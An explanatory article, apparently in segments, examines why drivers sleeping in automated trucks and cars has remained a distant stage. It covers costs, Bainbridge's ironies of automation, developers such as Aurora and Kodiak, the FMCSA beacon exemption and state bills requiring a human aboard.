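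Uber's self-driving truck still carried a licensed operator. One of the company's managers said in CCJ's *Uber’s autonomous venture eyes transfer hubs for driverless vehicles* that Uber had "a lot more work to do" before it could remove that person. Uber stopped the programme a few months later.

Other developers took up the model. Embark, a start-up that helped to popularise it, laid off most of its staff in 2023, and the software company Applied Intuition then bought it. Torc, owned by Daimler Truck, and the start-up Kodiak (now Kodiak AI) have continued with the model. By 2024, Transport Topics regarded the model as the leading use for automated trucks. Starsky Robotics had instead tried using remote drivers who could take control on difficult stretches, but it shut down in 2020.

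A truck with no one aboard cannot wake a driver when something fails, so its system must handle every fault at least well enough to stop. Kodiak's technology chief, Andreas Wendel, says in ASME's *Andreas Wendel on Self-Driving Trucks* that the company's computer checks for more than 1,000 faults ten times a second. If a tyre bursts, he says, the truck stays within two or three inches of the centre of its lane and then pulls onto the shoulder. Someone must still come out to change the tyre, whereas an on-call driver in the cab could at least start the job or arrange it.

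Some of these trucks still have a person on board. In September 2026, Kodiak and the haulier Charger USA began carrying freight between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Kodiak planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*.

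The 435-mile (700 km) route takes 8.75 hours at 80 km/h. A lone driver can finish it in one shift but would have to rest before the return trip. A driverless tractor could be back in Dallas within a day.

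## Why is the arrangement regarded as a temporary stage?

Otto expected drivers to sleep in its trucks for some years, after which the trucks would run without them. Most developers still working on long-distance trucks have abandoned the idea of a sleeping driver and aim to run trucks with nobody aboard. Their reasons concern engineering, cost and human attention. People often treat these as a single reason, although each applies only to some uses. Much of the evidence about attention comes from drivers who had to stay awake.

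### A truck that can cope without its driver

The engineering argument is that a truck must be able to handle sudden dangers and stop safely without help before anyone can sleep in it. A truck that does both reliably would be about as safe on the motorway without a driver on board. On this view, the driver saves the haulier a delay or a call-out but does not make the trip safer.

Bainbridge (1983) proposed a similar rule for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, based on how quickly a plant can fail. If it can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a person can shut it down. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever that costs. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the system should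 do it automatically. A truck, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop within seconds, so its only driver could sleep.

In 2017, industry executives disagreed about how much warning a person needs before taking over the driving. Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the supplier Mobileye, said that with 30 seconds' notice a driver could go to sleep and let the car wake them, according to Insurance Journal's *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* (2017). Håkan Samuelsson, who ran Volvo Cars, said that a distracted person needs two minutes or more to return to driving, and that no sensor can see far enough ahead to give that much warning. The experiments with sleeping drivers support Samuelsson.

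The driver can still add some safety. If she wakes in time for her exit, the truck does not have to stop on the hard shoulder, where a van might hit it. After a breakdown, she can set out a warning triangle long before a recovery crew arrives. But she might also insist on driving while still groggy, a risk that does not exist in a truck with no one aboard. Nobody appears to have measured whether the benefits outweigh this risk.

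The argument also covers only motorways. A truck that can always stop safely may still be unable to refuel, pass a roadside inspection or find its way through a town. It may also stop far too often. A system could therefore be safe enough to carry a sleeping driver years before it is reliable enough to travel without one, and during those years an on-call driver would be useful.

### What the driver in the bunk costs

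Running a truck in the United States cost an average of $2.336 a mile in 2025, according to the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026), the trucking industry's own research body. Driver wages were $0.818 of that and benefits $0.210, as Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026) reports. Together they made up 44% of the total. Buying or leasing the truck cost only $0.283 a mile, and the average truck covered 85,991 miles that year, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026).

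These averages allow a rough comparison between the ways of keeping a truck moving.

| Who is aboard | People | Truck | Everything else | Total per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone driver | $1.03 | $0.28 | $1.03 | $2.34 |
| A team | $1.37 | $0.19 | $1.03 | $2.59 |
| An on-call driver | $0.69 | $0.19 | $1.03 | $1.91 |
| Nobody | $0 | $0.19 | $1.03 | $1.22 |

The calculation assumes that a truck that doesn't have to park while its driver rests covers 50% more miles a year, as on the 1,500 km trip, and that each person and each truck costs the same per year as now. "Everything else" includes fuel, the trailer, repairs and insurance. The table leaves out the price of the automation and, for the empty truck, the cost of transfer hubs, local drivers and control-room staff. It also understates the cost of the trucks that run further, since they wear out sooner.

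On these figures, replacing a team with an on-call driver would save the haulier 68 cents a mile, but the driver would still account for more than a third of the remaining cost. A haulier that has already paid for a Level 4 system could save up to another 69 cents a mile by removing the driver. That is a strong incentive in a business where general truckload carriers had operating margins below 1% in 2025, according to ATRI.

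The cab also costs money. ATRI notes that carriers of small shipments pay less for their trucks than most other large fleets because they mostly use day cabs, which have no bunk. A draft federal bill described in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) would stop regulators from requiring manual controls in automated vehicles that carry only goods. Manufacturers could then leave out the cab to save weight and make room for more cargo, but a truck that carries a sleeping driver would still need the bunk, the seat and the steering wheel.

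The table's figures for the on-call driver depend heavily on how she is paid and whether the law counts her hours in the bunk as duty. Most American long-haul drivers are paid by the mile, and if the haulier paid her the usual rate for the whole trip, the total would be $2.25, only 9 cents less than for a lone driver. The law matters even more. If her hours in the bunk counted as duty, then by the end of an 18.75-hour trip she would have been on duty too long to drive the last stretch. The truck would have to park for her break, so the haulier would gain almost no time from the automated system.

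The empty truck's row leaves out some costs, including local drivers. ATRI's figures for carriers of small shipments imply an average speed of about 46 mph, at which a driver costs about $47 an hour. If a relay needs two local drivers, and each spends an hour driving and an hour waiting and changing trailers, their four hours cost $188, or 20 cents a mile over the 1,500 km trip. That leaves 49 cents a mile of the saving to pay for hubs, remote assistants and breakdowns.

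On a 100-mile trip, the same $188 comes to $1.88 a mile, far more than paying one driver for the whole trip. In *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?*, McKinsey also doubts that relays can make money on trips under 100 miles, because the detours, checks and trailer changes cost too much.

Breakdowns could also cancel the saving. If each stop that needs someone on site costs the haulier $1,000, one such stop every 1,450 miles would cancel the 69 cents saved per mile. An on-call driver makes sense while stops are that frequent, but loses her value as they become rare.

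In spring 2026 the developer Bot Auto carried a commercial load over 230 miles between Houston and Dallas with nobody aboard. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) gives an early cost figure of $1.89 a mile, against $2.26 with a driver. The 16% saving is much less than the driver's 44% share of costs, so other costs seem to have offset more than half of what the company saved on the driver.

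The numbers are apparently the company's own, and they cover a single route that one person could easily drive in a shift. SupplyChainBrain's *Autonomous Trucks Could Be Cheaper Than Human Drivers by 2028* gives the cost with a driver as $2.55. The two baselines differ by 29 cents, most of the 37-cent saving. A researcher at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, estimated that driverless trucks would cut the total cost of ownership by at least 15% even on pessimistic assumptions, but expected many of those assumptions to prove wrong.

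Economics could also prolong the arrangement. In *Will Robotic Trucks Be “Sweatshops on Wheels?”*, the sociologist Steve Viscelli (2020) compares relays with "autopilot", in which the driver stays in the cab for the whole trip. A relay replaces one truck, one driver and one carrier with three trucks, two drivers and up to three carriers, and adds the cost of land beside the motorway. He reports that large trucking companies prefer autopilot, and he expects it to be cheaper unless the law counts the hours when the truck drives itself as working time. If he is right, low pay could keep drivers aboard long after they are no longer needed.

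### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge wrote mainly about operators who monitor automated plants. She argued that designers may want to remove the operator because people are unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary set of duties, with little thought given to how one person will manage them.

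She wrote that manual skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. People usually take over when something has already failed, which takes more skill than normal running. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens.

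Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training. *The ironies of automation*, a later review of published cases, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It could not establish how common the ironies were.

These are strong arguments against Levels 2 and 3, but they apply only partly to an on-call driver at Level 4. She does not have to watch anything, so the half-hour limit does not affect her, and the system can wake her early enough to look over the road and the route.

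The driver would still lose some skill. Driving at both ends of every trip would keep her in practice on streets and in yards, but she might go for months without driving at motorway speed. If fog stopped the truck halfway and the haulier wanted her to carry on by hand, she would have to do the kind of driving she had practised least, in poor visibility.

### Google's commuters

The best-known evidence that people stop paying attention comes from a Google trial described in Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). In autumn 2012, Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers drove onto the motorway, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time.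 They signed a promise to do so and knew that a camera was filming them.

The volunteers who tested Google's system liked it. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the volunteers broke their promise to watch the road, and one turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat so that he could charge his phone. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that would never need them to take over. Its other stated reason was that such cars could carry people who cannot drive.

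Five years later, Waymo showed reporters some of the footage, which included people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, said the company gave up on handovers a couple of days after the napping incident. The article dates the filmed tests to 2013, so they may not be the same drives.

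Neither account gives the number of volunteers or the number who stopped watching. The trial is good evidence that careful instructions, a signed promise and a camera do not keep everyone awake and attentive. It is weak evidence about sleeping on call, because the driver's attention was the only safeguard in these cars, whereas a Level 4 truck is meant to let its driver sleep.

### Why Google, Ford and Daimler Trucks skipped Level 3

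Waymo later argued against any handover between an automated system and a person, which would also rule out the on-call driver. Ford and Daimler Trucks had a narrower objection.

In February 2017, a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal reported that Ford engineers were dozing off while monitoring test cars, despite bells, buzzers, vibrating seats and a second engineer in the car. Ford denied that anyone had fallen asleep. It confirmed that it would not offer Level 3, according to ITS International's *Ford engineers falling asleep at the wheel* (2017). It reasoned that a highly automated car could give drivers "a false sense of security" and leave them struggling to regain control when the car reached its limits. Ford planned a car without a steering wheel or pedals for 2021.

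Ford has since changed its mind. In January 2026 it announced Level 3 driving for 2028, starting with a new range of cheaper electric vehicles, as Electrek's *Ford goes all in on L3 eyes-off driving* (2026) reports. The first will be a pickup costing about $30,000, according to InsideEVs (2026). Drivers have presumably not become better at taking over since 2017, so Ford's earlier refusal seems to have reflected the technology and market at that time more than a belief that people could never be attentive enough.

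When Daimler Trucks announced a €500 million investment in Level 4 trucks in January 2019, it said that Level 3 would not bring truck customers enough benefit to cover the cost of the technology (Daimler Truck, 2019). A Level 3 driver has to stay awake, so the truck would still have to park when the driver's hours ran out. The company argued that Level 4 trucks could run "practically around the clock".

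Less than four years earlier, the same group had wanted to keep the driver. In May 2015 its American brand Freightliner demonstrated a truck that steered itself on a motorway near Las Vegas. Al Pearson, who was in charge of testing, said that Freightliner was not interested in pursuing Level 4. "We want the truck to be the driver's partner," he added (Park, 2015, *Hands-off on the Highway*).

Pearson was using an older scale from the US road safety regulator, on which the driver of a Level 4 vehicle had no control at any point in the trip. A truck with a bunk and a steering wheel would not have qualified, however well it drove. He was rejecting the driverless truck, and his remark did not rule out that the partner might one day sleep. The group later changed course, which is a reason not to treat any company's statement about drivers as a forecast.

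### People who are aboard anyway

The economic argument fails for private cars because the owner is travelling for her own purposes, so there is no driver's wage to save. A manufacturer can save a little money by omitting the steering wheel, as Tesla has done with the Cybercab, but the owner can then travel only where the automated system works.

Some owners will also want to drive. In 2017 Samuelsson described a premium car as one its owner uses as an office in the morning and drives on a country road in the evening, according to Insurance Journal. Volvo planned a steering wheel that would tuck away, much like the one in Tensor's Robocar. As long as such a car cannot drive itself on every road, an owner who falls asleep on the motorway will sometimes have to wake up and drive. Owners would have to do this less often as the system became able to handle more roads, but they might still need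 to for years on farm tracks or in heavy snow.

An owner-operator, the kind of trucker Otto hoped to sell to, is in a similar position. Her own earnings are the labour cost that a driverless truck would save. She might sell the truck or hire it out, but she has no reason to replace herself with two local drivers and a place at a hub.

The first and last kilometres are a weaker reason for hired drivers to stay aboard, because on a busy route local drivers can cover them from hubs. In *Driverless*, Viscelli expects automated motorway trucks to increase the demand for these local drivers. But a hub needs regular traffic, and a haulier that collects timber from a different forest road each week may find it cheaper to send one person the whole way.

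Cargo that needs care can also be a reason to keep someone in the truck, depending on where the care is needed. Viscelli thinks petrol tankers will probably never be driverless, because somebody has to load and unload them carefully. But tankers cover few miles in a day, so their drivers would have little time to sleep on the way, and on a longer trip the person who unloads could wait at the destination. The case for someone in the bunk is stronger with live animals, or with frozen food in a trailer whose cooling might fail during the night.

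### The engineer who sleeps on call

Merchant ships use sleeping people as a backup for machinery, and few in the industry regard the practice as a temporary stage. Since the 1960s, many ships have sailed at night with nobody in the engine room. The engineers work there by day, set the alarms in the evening and go to bed, with one of them on call in a cabin.

SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, sets rules for these "periodically unattended machinery spaces". The alarm must reach the cabin of at least one engineer, and a further alarm must sound if nobody attends to the problem within a limited time. If a fault is immediately dangerous, the system must shut down the affected machinery without waiting for anyone. The engineer then comes down to find the cause and repair it.

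These ships divide the work as the on-call truck does, with automatic protection against sudden faults and a person for whatever can wait. The engineering argument is therefore correct on ships, but owners have kept the engineer because ships need maintenance by day and the nearest outside help may be days away at sea. Automation ended the routine night watch in the engine room, but the ships still carry someone who can be woken, even if being on call disturbs that person's sleep.

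A ship's engineer is a closer precedent for someone who wakes to fix a cooling unit than for someone who wakes to drive, because the engineer repairs machines and does not steer. An officer is normally awake on the bridge. In open water a ship can often drift for a while without its engine, and crews usually staff the engine room on the way into port. A truck driver, by contrast, wakes up to drive in traffic. If the truck breaks down, a mechanic can reach most motorways within hours.

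### Which uses could keep a sleeping driver

For regular freight between two hubs on a long motorway route, the on-call driver is probably temporary. The truck must already be safe while she sleeps, the distance spreads the cost of the hubs and local drivers over many miles, and the haulier pays her for hours when she does nothing. She would remain worth employing only while the truck stopped often enough to need her, or if the law let the haulier treat her sleep as unpaid rest.

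The engineering argument holds equally for irregular or remote routes, loads that need attention on the way, and trucks owned by their drivers, but in these cases it is a weaker reason to consider the arrangement temporary. The driver is aboard for work that the automated system does not do, and letting her sleep makes better use of her time. Such an arrangement could last for decades, as a similar one has on ships.

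Private cars could also keep the arrangement for a long time, because the cost argument does not apply and the owner decides when to wake. The human argument rules out a sleeper who must take over within seconds, in both cars and trucks, but a driver could still wake in a rest area, have a coffee and drive the last few kilometres home.

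## Why has the stage lasted longer than planned?

Otto estimated that drivers would be sleeping in its trucks by 2021. In late 2026, the people aboard automated trucks on American motorways still have to stay awake. The stage with a sleeping driver has yet to begin, and the one before it, in which an employee watches the system, has lasted years longer than developers expected. Private cars are further behind. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* notes that the UN rules of June 2026 came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed.

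### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts of when people could sleep in a private car have been the least accurate. At the TED conference in April 2017, Elon Musk said that Tesla owners would be able to go to sleep and wake up at their destination in about two years. In early 2019, he expected this to be possible by the end of 2020.

| Forecast | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
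| Otto, 2016 | Drivers asleep in its trucks by 2021 | Uber, its new owner, ended the truck programme in 2018 |
| Musk, 2017 | Tesla owners asleep on the way by 2019 | Owners still had to watch the road in December 2026 |
| Musk, 2019 | The same by the end of 2020 | The same |
| TuSimple, early 2021 | Nobody in its trucks that year | A first run with nobody aboard in December 2021, but no lasting service |
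| Aurora, 2021 | Driverless freight by the end of 2023 | Launch in May 2025 |

TuSimple kept its promise in a narrow sense when its empty truck drove about 80 miles through Arizona at night, with other vehicles ahead and behind to watch the road. A developer can choose the night, route and weather for such a run and has to succeed only once, while a freight service has to succeed every night, including in conditions a demonstration team would avoid.

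### The Level 3 cars that came and went

Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW all sold or leased cars with Level 3 systems, which let drivers look away from the road but not sleep. None of the three appears to offer one on a new car in December 2026.

Honda was first, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan from March 2021. The system worked only in slow motorway traffic, and Honda stopped making the Legend about a year later. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h, but has since replaced it with a Level 2 system.

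Mercedes went furthest. It met the international requirements for Level 3 in December 2021 and offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The system's top speed was 60 km/h at first and later 95 km/h. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it. An owner who spent half an hour in suitable traffic on 200 days a year would have paid $25 an hour to look away from the road, plus the cost of the hardware.

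Mercedes left the system out of the refreshed S-Class and EQS in 2026 because demand was weak, costs were high, and it had lost its supplier of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* reports that the old computers could not have run the system even at 100 km/h, let alone at the 130 km/h that Mercedes wanted.

Automated driving is harder at higher speeds partly because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², a car needs about 87 metres to stop from 95 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h. The system therefore has to recognise a stationary car nearly twice as far away, not counting the distance travelled before braking starts.

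Jörg Burzer, Mercedes' technology chief, now says the company was too early. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Mercedes intends to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. Auto.cz disagrees and has better evidence. It cites the company's head of driver assistance, who said in June that Mercedes was not giving up Level 3, and Burzer, who spoke in October of a new version in the coming years. But Mercedes has not set a date for that version and meanwhile sells a Level 2 system that also works in cities.

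### How Aurora's observers left, returned and left again

Aurora, the developer that bought Uber's self-driving division, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody aboard at the start of May 2025. Within about two weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat because Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, asked it to, citing prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the truck did not need the observer to drive safely.

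In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of driverless trucks, based on a model from another manufacturer, International. Roush, which fits the trucks with Aurora's equipment, aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

The size of Aurora's driverless fleet depends on which trucks are counted. In April 2026 Aurora reported 109 trucks to US regulators and said it wanted 200 by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026). In early December a German investor article, *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), reported only that more than 20 driverless trucks were built or in the fleet. The larger figure probably includes older trucks that still need an observer, and the smaller one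 only the new generation.

Late parts and quality checks slowed assembly of Aurora's new trucks in the autumn, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). Aurora planned to add 20 trucks a week from early December. If it started with just over 20 and kept to that rate, it would have about 100 by the end of the year.

Aurora's next target is 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026). To get there from 200 at the end of 2026, the company would have to multiply its fleet by about 3.5 every year for four years. Adding 20 trucks a week, it would take nearly 29 years.

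### Kodiak's last few per cent

Kodiak first removed people from its trucks where traffic was lightest. Since December 2024, trucks with its system have worked without anyone aboard in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. Its motorway trucks still carried an observer in autumn 2026. Over four years they had delivered more than 1,300 loads for the furniture retailer IKEA, or about six a week, and Kodiak said it was only months away from making these deliveries with no one in the cab.

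Kodiak wants to finish its safety case, the structured argument that the truck is safe enough, before it removes the observer. It publishes the share of claims and evidence that are "materially complete". Kodiak AI (2026) announced 93% on 8 September, and The Trucker reported 96% for the end of that month. At that pace the company would have finished by mid-November, but on 1 December *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described Kodiak's first driverless motorway service as approaching.

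The percentage measures how much paperwork and testing is done, not how safe the truck is. The last few claims could well be the hardest to support, and one serious fault could force engineers to revisit claims they had already marked complete. Kodiak still had until the end of the month to meet its target.

### Rare events, weather and proof

A hazard that turns up once in a million miles hardly matters in a demonstration. In the three months to 9 January 2026, 34 Aurora trucks drove just over 500,000 miles. Over 500,000 miles, the chance of never meeting such a hazard is about 61% (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). A fleet of 30,000 trucks, each driving 129,000 miles a year (50% more than today's average), would meet it more than ten times a day.

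There are many such hazards, and engineers cannot list them all in advance. An attentive observer might handle some of the sudden ones, but a driver asleep in the bunk could not.

Bad weather causes longer interruptions. An hour of freezing rain can block a six-hour trip. A truck with nobody aboard has to wait until it passes, while a person aboard might be able to drive on. Developers have concentrated on the southern United States, where snow and ice are less common. Supporters of a bill in Alaska argue that nobody has shown that automated trucks can cope with the state's winters, and a good record in Texas would not show that they can.

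Proving that a truck is safe takes far longer than making it drive well. American trucks are involved in very roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Suppose that an automated truck were exactly as dangerous. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the crash rate per mile. For that chance to fall below 5%, *rn* has to reach about 3:

*n* = 3 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 100,000,000) = 200 million miles

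A developer would therefore need 200 million miles without a fatal crash to be reasonably sure its trucks were no more dangerous than average. Aurora's 34 trucks would have taken about 100 years to cover that distance, and 200 trucks each driving 129,000 miles a year would need almost eight years. A major software update might also weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

No developer can wait that long, so safety cases combine road miles with simulations, track tests and analysis of what happens when parts fail. Less serious crashes also provide evidence sooner because they are more common. But these safety cases depend on judgement, for instance about whether a simulated pedestrian behaves like a real one. Developers, regulators and truck makers can disagree about when the evidence is sufficient.

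### Three triangles on the road

In the United States, an old rule about broken-down trucks became a serious obstacle to running trucks with no one on board. If a truck stops on a motorway or its shoulder for any reason other than traffic, the driver must set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. One goes about three metres from the truck and the other two about 30 metres away, one in each direction.

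A developer could station crews along the route to do this, but it would need many. Someone driving at 90 km/h covers 15 km in ten minutes, so each crew could look after at most 30 km of road, 15 km in either direction. The roughly 370 km between Houston and Dallas would take at least 13 crews, even if none had to turn round at a junction or wait in traffic.

In 2023 Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking, to let it use flashing lights on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024 because the request lacked "necessary monitoring controls", according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). Aurora sued, then dropped the case after receiving a temporary waiver in October 2025. A year later the FMCSA granted an exemption that runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031.

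Other developers of Level 4 trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet the conditions (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). The truck needs amber beacons visible from the front and rear, and must switch them on within five minutes of stopping. Its ordinary hazard lights must also stay on. Operators have five days to report any crash that involves the required use of the beacons.

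The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, opposed the exemption. It argued that drivers may not see a beacon round a bend or over a hill, and that the lights could fail along with the rest of the truck. A triangle needs no power. The FMCSA replied that triangles fall over and that people sometimes forget them or put them in the wrong place. It also said it had no data to suggest that beacons fail more often.

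Little data was available. In the three months when 34 Aurora trucks drove just over 500,000 miles, the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total. Aurora reported that they worked without a fault, which shows that the lights are reliable but is little evidence of whether approaching drivers notice them in time. The crash reports should eventually provide better evidence.

The Truckload Carriers Association, which supports the exemption, points out that beacons spare people from walking beside fast traffic. This matters particularly for an on-call driver. If the truck stopped while she was asleep, she would have ten minutes to get up, dress and carry triangles along a dark motorway, while sleep inertia is at its worst. The exemption does not cover trucks with human drivers, and it is unclear whether it would help her, but it does weaken one reason for having her aboard, which is to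 set out the triangles.

The exemption may also face a challenge in court. Kostas Giannoulias, who carries freight by van in Texas and Oklahoma, had already asked a federal appeals court to overturn Aurora's earlier waivers, arguing that they exposed him to a greater risk of hitting a stationary truck. The FMCSA called this danger speculative. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the waiver while it considered the case. Giannoulias asked it to reconsider the same day, citing material he said came from an Aurora employee.

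### Truck makers' consent and investors' money

Most developers of automated driving systems don't build trucks. They need a manufacturer to supply trucks with backup steering, brakes and power, and the manufacturer has its own reputation and liability to protect. When Paccar asked for an observer, Aurora had already finished its safety case and run trucks without one. Aurora still agreed, because it could hardly run a freight business without the cooperation of the company that made its trucks.

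Aurora also had to wait for a purpose-built truck and a factory that could produce it in quantity. Such delays are very expensive because a developer pays its engineers for years before it has much to sell. In the third quarter of 2026, Aurora lost $234 million on revenue of $3 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

With just over $1 billion in cash and short-term investments, the company could cover about four more quarters like that one. This is a rough estimate, because accounting losses include some non-cash costs and the company may raise more money. TuSimple, Embark and Locomation all had working prototypes and still left the business. When a developer closes, much of its evidence about its own system loses its value, and the next company has to start again.

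Customers have also been cautious. In October 2026 Charger Logistics signed a letter of intent for up to 500 trucks fitted with Aurora's system, for delivery in 2027 and 2028, but the letter does not oblige Charger to buy any. Aurora also published its quarterly results that day, and its shares fell by 13%.

### Bills that would keep a person in the truck

Several state legislatures have tried to require a human aboard. None of these bills would have created a job for a sleeping driver.

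Colorado's HB1286 would have required someone with a commercial driver's licence to ride in the truck, monitor its driving and intervene when necessary. For hazardous cargo, that person would have had to sit in the driver's seat. Letting the driver sleep in the bunk would have been an offence, just like running the truck with no one in the cab. The fine would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence.

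HB1286 passed the House by 59 votes to 4 and the Senate by 27 to 8 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 28 May 2026. Both majorities were large enough to override the veto, but the legislative session had already ended. Polis had vetoed a similar bill a year earlier, and an early version of HB1286 would have avoided another veto by putting the matter to voters. According to the Miami Herald, Polis wrote that his office had suggested a narrower requirement.

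The requirement would have expired in September 2031, after the state patrol reported on its effects. That would have given Colorado five years to watch how driverless trucks performed elsewhere. However, the state patrol and the transport department both testified against the bill, according to the record of a Senate committee hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Polis leaves office in January 2027, so any third attempt would go to a new governor.

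| State and bill | What it would require | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB1286 (2026) | A licensed driver aboard who monitors the truck | Passed, then vetoed on 28 May 2026 |
| Alaska HB217 (2026) | A qualified operator aboard trucks over 10,000 lb, ready to take over | Passed the House; before the Senate in the session's last week |
| Nevada SB395 (2025) | A human operator aboard heavy automated trucks | Did not become law |
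| California AB 316 (2023) and AB 2286 (2024) | A human operator aboard heavy automated trucks | Both vetoed |

It is unclear whether Alaska's Senate voted on its bill in time. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* reported in spring 2026 that no state had enacted such a ban and that about three dozen had explicitly allowed automated trucks to test or operate. The foundation favours light regulation and opposed the Colorado bill.

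These bills have therefore done little to delay driverless trucks directly, and Texas, where Aurora and Kodiak do most of their work, already allows such trucks. The bills may still influence where developers go next. A truck that has to pick up an observer at the Colorado border loses most of its advantage on a cross-country trip.

A Missouri bill to allow driverless vehicles passed the House in 2026 but never reached a final Senate vote, according to Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks*. In California, the Teamsters union sued in August over new state rules for automated vehicles, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026).

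### What an awake observer would add

The unions say they want a person aboard to protect both safety and jobs. In Teamsters Local 455's *COLORADO TEAMSTERS DEMAND STATEWIDE REFERENDUM ON DRIVERLESS TRUCKS* (2026), Nate McCarty, a Colorado Teamster who has driven heavy trucks for 22 years, calls driverless trucks in the Rocky Mountains a danger to other motorists and a threat to thousands of livelihoods. In CBS News' *Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks*, he said that drivers he knows see the technology in their trucks fail almost every day, and that drivers make commonsense decisions that a computer cannot.

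McCarty's experience is with driver assistance, which relies on him to catch its mistakes, so it is limited evidence about a Level 4 system with backups. OOIDA makes a stronger argument, that human drivers matter most when complex systems fail. A person can smell smoke or notice that the load has shifted, even if the truck has no sensor for it.

Developers reply that people cause most crashes. Polis also gave driver error as a reason for his first veto. McCarty objected that this groups professional drivers with everyone else on the road. He has a point, and the argument also assumes that the software will make fewer errors than the drivers it replaces. The industry association AVIA told Colorado's legislators that automated vehicles had driven more than 145 million miles on American roads with a "tremendous safety record". But that total includes robotaxis, which mostly drive in cities and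 weigh far less than a loaded truck.

AVIA also said that the bill would effectively ban automated trucks. The bill would legally have allowed a truck to drive itself with an observer aboard, but AVIA was largely right about the cost. The haulier would pay for both the automation and the driver, and the truck would still have to park when the driver's hours ran out.

Neither side has measured what an observer adds on a long trip. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring suggests that a person who watches a reliable truck for ten hours would miss many sudden dangers. That person could still help with slower dangers and after the truck stops. A driver who slept until the truck woke her could do much of this too, and would be better rested, but neither side has proposed it.

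### Empty trucks before sleeping motorists

For trucks, the stage with a person aboard is ending on a few motorways in the southern United States. The FMCSA has removed the main federal obstacle, and Aurora has a truck whose manufacturer accepts an empty cab. But even 200 driverless trucks would be a tiny part of a national fleet in the millions, and on icy or mountainous routes the observer may stay for years. Where the observer leaves, the truck will probably run with nobody aboard, skipping the stage in which a driver sleeps in the cab.

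Private cars are moving more slowly because their makers have a harder product to sell and less to gain from it. Aurora can pick one motorway, inspect every truck before it leaves and offer customers a saving on wages. Carmakers have to satisfy owners who drive wherever they like, skip maintenance and weigh the system's price against that of other optional extras. Mercedes' buyers were unwilling to pay for a system that worked only in traffic jams. The Level 2 systems that have replaced it are cheaper and do more, but the driver has to watch the road at all times.

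Burzer expects Level 4 in production Mercedes cars only after 2030, later than the company's earlier aim of 2028 to 2030. He also expects the cars to gain abilities gradually. If the first cars can drive themselves only on motorways, an owner who falls asleep on the way home will still have to wake up and take over at the exit.

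## What does the long wait do to road safety?

Developers are still working towards vehicles that can drive safely while the driver sleeps. Meanwhile, many people travel in vehicles that steer and brake well enough to make a trip dull, but still need someone awake for when the system makes a mistake or reaches its limits.

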